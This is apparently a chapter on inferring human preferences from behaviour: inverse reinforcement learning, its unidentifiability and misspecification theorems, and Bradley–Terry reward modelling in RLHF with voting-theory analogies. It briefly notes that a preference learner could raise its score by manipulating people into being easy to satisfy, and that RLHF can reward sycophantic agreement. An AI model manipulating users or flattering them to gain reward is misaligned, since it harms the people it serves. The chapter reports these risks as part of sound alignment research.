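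## What behaviour reveals without assumptions, and with wrong ones

The guarantees in the previous section are about predicting choices. A learner could predict every choice a person will ever make and still not know what the person wants, because people make mistakes and their choices alone don't show which ones are mistakes. Someone who walks out into the rain without an umbrella may have forgotten it, or may like getting wet. The learner can't tell which without assuming something about how the person makes mistakes.

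### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by trying to infer the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000 with two aims, to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that perform well. A reward function helps with the second aim because it is often a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in every situation.

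Errors in the inferred reward function matter less when IRL is used to copy an expert. A program that learns helicopter stunts from a pilot can use any reward function that leads to good stunts, even if the pilot's own aims are different. But a program that is supposed to act on someone's wishes needs that person's actual reward function.

The usual setting has a set of world states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The person's behaviour is the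 policy p(R), from which the learner has to infer both p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the environment's dynamics and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in states that have never come up. More observation can't help, because the learner can already predict everything the person does.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

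The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

So the person's complete behaviour rules out no reward function. It rules out only the planners that couldn't produce that behaviour under any reward function, and there are very few of those.

Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity in IRL. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice, so it doesn't matter that the learner can't detect it. A particular environment may also never make the person choose between two things they value, as in the grid where both paths end at the goal. If the person always acts optimally, watching them in enough other environments resolves this second ambiguity. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity that arises when the planner is unknown, because for any reward function, some planner would produce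 the person's behaviour in every environment.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the learner needs the probability of the behaviour given a reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. This has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. What the person does is a fact about the world, while the claim that they would have been better off doing something else needs a further premise.

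### A person with an umbrella

Suppose someone leaves their umbrella at home when it's dry and takes it when it rains, except on mornings when they are late. Most people would say this person wants to stay dry, finds an umbrella a slight nuisance to carry, and forgets it when rushed. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy π exactly, including this one.

The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. Pairing it with a reward function that is zero everywhere describes a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway.

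The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It goes with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does in each state, and 0 for anything else:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

Under this pair, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. On late mornings they want to get wet.

The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Choosing the action with the lowest −R_π is the same as choosing the one with the highest R_π, so the behaviour is again π. This pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses wrongly.

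| Planner | Reward function | The late, rainy mornings | What a robot would do to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but forgetful in a rush | Staying dry, less a little for carrying | A mistake | Hand over the umbrella |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Neither good nor bad | Anything or nothing |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the person does | What the person wanted | Leave the umbrella at home |
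| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the person does | The worst choice, as usual | Hand over the umbrella |

In the last row, the robot does the right thing on late mornings, but by accident. It would also take the umbrella away on all other rainy days and insist on it when the sun is out.

A cautious robot might look for a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. No such policy exists. The regret of a policy under a reward function is how much less it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for robots whose reward signal may be corrupt:

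max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function)

This follows from considering the reward function R under which the worst policy has the most regret, along with its negative, −R. If the robot's policy earns a total of x under R, it earns −x under −R. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R, which is the largest possible regret. So at least one of the two regrets is half of that gap or more.

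For example, suppose a robot decides on each of ten days whether to pack an umbrella, and each decision is worth 1 if it matches what the person wants and −1 if it doesn't. The largest possible regret is 20. If the robot packs the umbrella on alternate days, its regret is 10 whether the person always wants the umbrella or never does. Its regret is 20 if the person wants the umbrella only on the other days.

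### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

A learner with no assumptions unsurprisingly fails, just as the café learner that allowed every pattern of likes and dislikes couldn't predict the next drink. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the usual remedy, a soft bias towards simple hypotheses, fails here.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A learner with a prior that favours simplicity in this sense halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the hypothesis's shortest program.

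If a pair fits the behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair, plus a short instruction to apply one to the other, is therefore a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs is also easy to build from the policy. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions. The degenerate pairs are therefore barely more complex than the policy, so they are close to the simplest pairs that fit.

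Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest program for the person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long and that each of these constructions adds at most 200 bits. Every pair that fits the behaviour then needs at least 999,800 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,200. If a pair that correctly separates the person's wishes from their mistakes needs 1,010,000 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as probable under the prior. No observation can change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

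The same reasoning applies to a negated version of the correct pair. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that negates any reward function before applying p. Adding two minus signs takes very few bits, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try several ways to fix the prior. Penalising slow programs changes little, since a degenerate pair can run about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

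### Which steps are proofs

The results about the degenerate and reversed pairs are theorems, given a programming language in which the constructions above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove their conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because they have no formal definition of a correct or reasonable pair. Such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

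They support the conjecture with evidence that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner has to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person, not just include a general tendency.

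Much of this detail seems to depend on who is judging. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. I find this the weakest part of their case, because some very short theories also took thousands of years to find.

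The conjecture could be false. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour works by computing plans from goals, then it already contains the planner and the reward function, and identifying them might take only a few more bits. The correct pair would then be about as simple as its reverse and the three degenerate pairs. This would weaken the result but not remove it, because the data still couldn't tell the learner which of these pairs is correct.

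Another objection is that the same argument would imply that physics needs normative assumptions, which few people believe. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and one could construct a degenerate split in which the "laws" output the entire history whatever the initial conditions were. But any split that gives the right history is good enough for predicting what will happen, whereas a robot that serves someone keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so a wrong split changes what the robot does.

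The result also depends on the language in which the learner measures length. The lengths that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. One can design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and a learner using it would get the right answer immediately. But the language's designer would have to know the correct pair already, so this would only move the assumption from the prior into the language.

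### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it can't deduce from observation. Examples are "people don't usually want to get soaked on the way to work" and "people forget things when they are late". Assuming that the person is always rational is also normative, as is assuming Boltzmann rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, because there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming that everyone is nearly rational, and a few weak assumptions might be enough for the learner to infer the rest from data.

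The choice of assumption has practical effects. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product. If the learner assumes that people are rational regardless of what they have just seen, it concludes that they like the product. If it assumes that manipulation disrupts the planner, it concludes that they are now acting against their unchanged wishes. Both conclusions fit the purchases. A system built on the first assumption can raise its own score by changing people's behaviour until they are easy to satisfy.

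One reply to the theorem is to use other kinds of data. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, whose strong hand loses only if Bob has two particular tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That only helps if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables to inspect.

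Another source is behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that uses such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose or what they wrongly believe about their surroundings. It proposes training a system to map behaviour directly to rewards, without an explicit model of the planner. If an experimenter pays people to reach a goal and they keep taking a longer route than necessary, the learner can tell that they are making a mistake. This doesn't refute the theorem, because someone has to supply the known rewards. The learner also has to assume that people make similar mistakes on tasks where the reward is unknown, and that assumption may be least safe for the decisions that matter most to them. Asking people what they want has a similar limitation, because their answers are also behaviour, and the learner has to assume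 something about when people know what they want and say it.

The other main reply starts from the fact that people constantly infer what others want, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann reason that they must share assumptions about one another's goals and mistakes that go beyond favouring simple explanations. Psychologists have tested for some of these assumptions, and a designer could try to build them into a machine. This is in some tension with the earlier argument, which relied on how much people's judgments of rationality vary. Both can hold if people mostly agree about umbrellas but mostly don't about puzzles with gambles, though a machine with the shared assumptions would then be unreliable where people disagree. Agreement also doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

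### Three standard models of behaviour

In practice, designers of IRL systems fix the planner in advance by choosing a behavioural model. This model is always slightly wrong, so they then have to ask how much the error matters.

The three most common models all use a discount factor γ between zero and one, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its value. They also use Q(s, a), the largest total of discounted rewards a person can expect from taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices afterwards.

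Under the optimality model, the person takes only actions with the highest Q.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action follows the formula given earlier, with Q(s, a) in place of the reward of an option.

Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ·(reward at step t + α·entropy of the choice at step t)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and α sets the weight on entropy. A person who fits this model gives up some reward to keep their behaviour varied, so they favour places that offer many options.

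The last two models can disagree about what a person will do most often, even though they can seem almost the same. Suppose someone chooses between a café with one drink worth 1 and a café with ten drinks worth 0.5 each, with β and α set to 1 and no discounting. The Boltzmann model gives the first café a 62% chance because its best drink is better. Under maximum causal entropy, the ten options add ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the second café's value, and the first café's chance falls to 14%. If a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality but the person follows maximum causal entropy, the learner infers that the second café's drinks are worth 2.8 each and takes the person there, although the first café's drink is worth more to them.

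### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors these models can tolerate. They assume the learner has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under its model. They then ask whether that reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

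| Model | Same best policies | Same order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Tolerates no error | Fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Tolerates any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent and no action has zero probability | Tolerates only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Tolerates only a wrong α |

The optimality model does badly because it uses little of the behaviour. If someone always picks coffee, a learner that assumes optimality learns nothing about whether they prefer tea to water. If the person picks tea once by mistake, the learner must conclude that they like tea exactly as much as coffee.

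Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer when the learner only needs to find the best option. People can make many kinds of systematic errors among the other options, and the learner will still find the best one as long as they pick it more often than any other. The learner may get the order of the remaining options wrong, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable. A wrong β does no harm, because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward, which doesn't change the order of policies.

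All of these results assume that the learner has the right discount factor and dynamics. If either is wrong, none of the three models guarantees even the correct optimal policies.

### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a person who discounts by 0.9 a step is indifferent between a biscuit now and a slice of cake three steps later. The delayed cake has to be worth as much as the biscuit, so

0.9³ × cake = biscuit, and cake = biscuit / 0.729 ≈ 1.37 biscuits

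A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 does the same calculation with 0.5³ = 0.125, and infers that the cake is worth 8 biscuits. This explains the person's choice perfectly, but it mistakes patience for a strong liking for cake. If the learner can then serve either one slice of cake or seven biscuits straight away, it serves the cake, although the person would have preferred even two biscuits, assuming a second biscuit is worth as much as the first.

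This is a large error in the discount factor. With an assumed value of 0.89, the learner would put the cake at 1.42 biscuits, which is only 3% too high. But the error in the cake's value grows with the delay, reaching 40% after 30 steps, and after 100 steps the learner's figure is three times the true value. Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount also vary widely, so a designer can't look up the right number.

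In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that there is no guarantee that a small mistake in the discount factor will do only limited damage over a limited time. In 2023, when they could test only for an exact match between the best policies, they had presumed that the damage would be limited in roughly this way.

Their explanation uses potential shaping, a way to move reward from one step to another without changing behaviour. Suppose a robot learns from someone who can walk to the garden directly or through the kitchen. Any reward function that fits the person's behaviour at an assumed discount factor of 0.9 will still fit if we add 90 for entering the kitchen and subtract 100 for the next step, out into the garden. The penalty comes one step later, so it counts as 90 and the two changes cancel. But if the person's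 real discount factor is 0.89, the penalty counts as only 89, and the change adds 1 to the value of the kitchen route. With 9,000 and 10,000 in place of 90 and 100, it adds 100. These numbers can be arbitrarily large, so some of the reward functions that fit the data perfectly put the kitchen above everything the person cares about.

### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

Skalse and Abate needed a measure of distance between reward functions to state this result. Ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, doesn't work. A reward function and a copy with every number multiplied by 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same decisions. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite order.

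They use a measure called a STARC metric, which removes the differences that don't affect decisions before it compares anything:

1. Collect all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same. Take the smallest of them.
2. Divide it by its own length, so that scale no longer matters.
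3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplied by suitable constants, it also gives an upper and a lower limit on the most a person could lose if a robot optimised one reward function instead of the other.

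A reward function under which all policies are equally good is at a distance of exactly 0.5 from every reward function that distinguishes between them. By the theorem, if the learner's discount factor differs from the person's at all, and the person's actions have any effect on what happens next, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. In the worst case, the learner therefore does no better than one that ignores the data and treats all policies as equally good.

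The same theorem holds for dynamics, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery floor. Someone who tries to step right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with a probability of one third. One reward function gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite values for landings on the left, nobody can tell them apart by watching the person on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step lands as aimed, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

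In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that even a learner with correct models of the person and the slippery floor may infer a reward function that, on a different floor, is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one.

A similar result holds for small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable with a finite sample. It covers any model in which a slight change in rewards leads to only a slight change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Someone who picks coffee 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing these two people does little harm, since neither cares much. However, Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions with very small values doesn't solve the problem. A reward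 function can have large values that consist almost entirely of bonuses and penalties that cancel, leaving only a tiny real preference.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems are about guarantees, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The kitchen example needs a person or learner with a bonus of 9,000 that almost exactly cancels a penalty of 10,000 one step later. Hardly anyone has such preferences, and a learner with a soft bias towards small rewards wouldn't choose them when a simpler reward function fits equally well. In the cake example, where the learner had only two values to compare, using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 made very little difference over three steps.

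Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the hypothesis space may remove the pairs of reward functions that break the guarantee. For example, if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. Similarly, if the true reward function has a 95% probability of belonging to some set of likely candidates, the learner always picks from that set when it can, and the model is robust to the error within that set, then the learner succeeds at least 95% of the time. The designer still has to find a set small enough to exclude the bad pairs and large enough to include what the person wants. I expect a sensible set to help a great deal with discounting over short periods, but the theorems don't quantify how much.

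A soft bias towards simple reward functions is more useful here than it was against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The designer has already fixed the planner, so a strange reward function can no longer be paired with a strange planner that makes it fit the behaviour. But any error in the planner causes an error in the inferred reward function, as in the cake example.

There is much less experimental evidence than theory. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested IRL with a range of models of human irrationality from psychology. Skalse and Abate report that wrong behavioural models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward in those tests, and that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This suggests that improving a model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect, a conclusion that the worst-case results alone don't support. Attempts to learn a person's biases from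 data have run into practical difficulties.

The main theorems also don't cover some of the most obvious errors in the standard models. All three models assume exponential discounting, while people seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, and none gives losses more weight than gains. Skalse and Abate listed both as open problems in 2024 and published a paper on agents with non-exponential discounting the following year.

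*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning what to do, on assumptions it describes as weaker than noisy optimality. It points out that earlier methods, including those that allow for mistakes, treat a person's policy as fixed over time. The new method should suit a beginner whose early choices are poor guides to what they want, though it still requires an assumption about how people learn.

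Varied data can also help with dynamics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the learner observes behaviour in environments whose dynamics differ enough, the reward function it learns will carry over to new environments, even if the data don't identify the true reward function. Seeing the person on both a slippery floor and a dry one would show whether they want to go left or right. But the learner still needs a behavioural model to interpret their behaviour on each floor, because a person with an anti-greedy planner would walk the wrong way on both.

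## Fitting every comparison with a single score

Companies that train chatbots on human judgments mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators choose between two responses to a prompt, and the companies use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators never supply scores, so the scores depend on what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about the annotators' choices.

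### The formula and the loss

For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss over all comparisons as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

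The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

The formula gives each response one score, regardless of which response it is compared with. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, the learner has to find 999 numbers (only differences matter, so one score can be zero) instead of 499,500 separate win rates. Picking the best response also takes less computation. With 16 candidates, it takes 16 scores, while a model that can only compare responses has 120 pairs to consider.

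Single scores also make preferences transitive, meaning that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. This lets the learner predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each score gap is about 0.85, so the gap between A and C is about 1.69 and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Transitivity also means the chatbot always has a best response to aim for, or several tied for best.

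The same function, σ, links the score gap to the choice rate for every pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general form, in which σ can be replaced by any increasing function that treats the two responses symmetrically. Fixing the function in advance lets the learner estimate how much better one response is from how often people choose it. With σ, the loss is also convex in the scores, so a learner that gives every response its own score can't get stuck in a poor solution. A neural network doesn't have this guarantee, and networks that share this loss can still learn different things. The drawback is that a choice rate may reflect how easy a difference is to notice. If almost every annotator spots a spelling mistake but few spot a dangerous error in a drug dose, the fitted scores penalize the spelling mistake more.

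Finally, the formula has no term for who is choosing, so the company can pool a few answers from each of thousands of annotators as if they came from one person. A separate model for each annotator would need far more answers from each. But the pooled score describes the annotators as a group. Shapira and colleagues point out that if annotators favour responses that agree with them, the learned reward will favour agreement too.

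### When preferences go in a circle

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that human preferences contain cycles, which arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the company samples the three pairs equally often.

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, with the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its observed win rates. Here each response wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so they are the best fit, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for tossing a coin, whereas predicting the three win rates correctly would give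 0.61. More data would not help, just as it did not help the additive learner in the café.

If the company never compares C with A, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly but predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when A really wins 30%. This is worse in one way, because the company couldn't detect the mistake from its training data.

Preferences pooled across people can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. If a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory.

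### Two groups and the Borda count

Disagreement can distort the scores even without a cycle. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if every pair is sampled equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so B ranks first.

| Comparison | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
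|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted win rates differ from the observed ones for every pair, but each response's fitted rates add up to the same total as its observed rates. These totals are 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C. A response with a higher score has a higher fitted total, so the scores must rank the responses by their observed totals.

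Ranking by total win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses this way whenever something the model can't see affects people's choices. They call this hidden context, and it can include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received or a lapse of attention. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly and a separate score for every response.

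The result in the example depends on uniform sampling. If the company shows annotators A against B more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores put A first. The winner then depends on how the company collects data, though perhaps nobody thought of that decision as a choice between voting rules.

### Which response should win

The argument for A is that it would win a vote against either rival. B's lead also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 55 to 45. But 45% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is a reasonable compromise.

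Knowing how strongly people feel could settle which response is better, but comparisons don't record this. Suppose each person rates the responses from 0 to 1. If the larger group rates A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the smaller group rates B at 1 and A at 0, the averages are 0.945 for B and 0.55 for A. If instead the larger group rates B at 0.1 and the smaller group rates A at 0.9, the averages are 0.505 for B and 0.955 for A. Each group prefers the same response in both cases, so the comparisons are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

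Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Reading about it is a small nuisance to these users but very valuable to the rest, so mentioning it has the higher average utility, but RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. A majority vote on the two options would have the same effect, so the fault isn't specific to the Borda count. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, they note, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

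They also prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. So Bradley–Terry training works well when people are merely noisy, but less well when groups of people differ about particular responses.

The Borda count also rewards annotators for lying. If everyone in the larger group claims to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00. A, that group's first choice, then wins with its unchanged total of 1.10.

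### What pairwise answers leave out

Win rates don't always reveal whether annotators fall into groups, because different populations can produce identical rates. If half of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if nobody has any preference and everyone picks at random. A company might want to offer the first population two kinds of chatbot, which would be pointless for the second.

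Raheja and Pochhi report a general result of this kind, credited to Qin and colleagues, that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types and the learner needs rankings of three or more responses. In the example, rankings of all three would show only two orders in the divided population and all six in the indifferent one. Pairwise comparisons can still identify the mix in some cases. When 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and everyone prefers B to C, the only mix of consistent rankings that fits is the one above.

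*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that better estimation can't recover such distinctions from anonymous either–or answers, and considers two ways to collect richer data. One is to ask the same annotator the same question again. People with firm opposing views would repeat their answers, while people who picked at random would change theirs half the time. The other is to let annotators decline to choose, so that forced guesses aren't mistaken for preferences. Both require more work from annotators for each usable comparison.

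### When scores must follow from features

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes the score from features of the text. With this restriction, the model can score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They treat annotators as voters, each with their own weights, and test training methods against two requirements from voting theory. Under Pareto optimality, if every voter prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score. Under pairwise majority consistency, if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the scores must follow that ranking. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry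 loss, or almost any other convex loss, fails both. (A later paper found a wrong value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one voter. Suppose someone judges responses by friendliness and accuracy, with weights of 0.1 and 1:

| Response | Friendliness | Accuracy | Value to the person |
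|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The person ranks A first, C second and B third. If the squares of the learner's weights must add up to 1, the learner reduces its loss most by putting almost all the weight on friendliness, because that is the main way A differs from the others. It then ranks B above C, contradicting the person's ranking, even though it has no one else's preferences to satisfy.

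Training doesn't usually include this exact limit, but disagreement has a similar effect. When voters are split over a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a high loss on the votes that went the other way. The learner therefore behaves roughly as if the total size of its weights were fixed, and it uses them to fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features.

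A larger hypothesis space doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with suitably limited weights and any fixed width above one. Changing the data helps more. Under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length, though they can still contradict a consistent majority.

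Another option is to count only which response the majority prefers in each pair. This achieves majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule fails Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. If the features make it impossible to satisfy every majority, the rule has to violate one, and that one may be unanimous because the rule treats unanimous and narrow majorities alike. Ge and colleagues propose a method that meets both requirements. It counts how many rivals each response beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the highest count among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The method requires solving many separate optimisation problems, and it assumes that every voter's own ranking fits the features.

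Thousands of human annotators rarely agree unanimously, so a guarantee about unanimous preferences seldom applies. Hollender and Kraiczy think the guarantee matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a company trains one reward model on judgments made under each principle.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the problem using data from 2,710 groups of five people who ranked four statements written by a language model. For samples of 500 groups, they fitted linear rewards to 768 features of each statement. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the remaining majority preferences. A method designed to avoid reversals reduced these rates to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same features. The hypothesis space therefore contained much better rankings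 than the one selected by the Bradley–Terry loss. These figures cover the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements.

### Comparing responses without scoring them

The most direct way to allow cycles is to train a network that reads both responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can assign a 70% probability to each of the three preferences in the cycle. But then there may be no best response, so the company needs another definition of success for the chatbot.

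Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which takes its solution from game theory. Two chatbots each give a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The solution is a way of responding that no rival beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this means giving A, B and C a third of the time each. In the example with two groups, it means always giving A. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the solution is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn described in 1984. Nash learning therefore replaces the Borda count with a rule that chooses the majority's favourite whenever there is one. Anyone who thinks B should win in the example with two groups will still disagree with the result.

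Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that because the method maximises the average win rate, it still treats a response that some people love and others hate the same as one that everyone finds acceptable. They propose penalising bad outcomes more heavily, which requires someone to choose how heavily.

The method also takes more computation, because a response's value depends on its opponents, which change as the chatbot learns. A general solver for two-player games would train two chatbots, but here a single chatbot can play against itself, because one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options. The method still needs reliable predictions for far more pairs than there are responses, and it can't infer the missing ones by assuming transitivity.

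### Mixtures and distributions

A mixture model fits a separate single score for each group of people. With two groups it can represent the 55–45 split exactly, and a company could use it to give different users different responses. However, the learner has to find out how many groups there are and who belongs to each, and anonymous comparisons may not contain this information. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) estimates the number of groups along with their preferences, but from rankings combined with ratings, in settings such as review panels and a survey on sushi. It notes that ranking is mentally demanding for judges. If the chatbot must give everyone the same response, someone still has to decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

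Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distribution of scores for each response, which doesn't require the learner to identify groups. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

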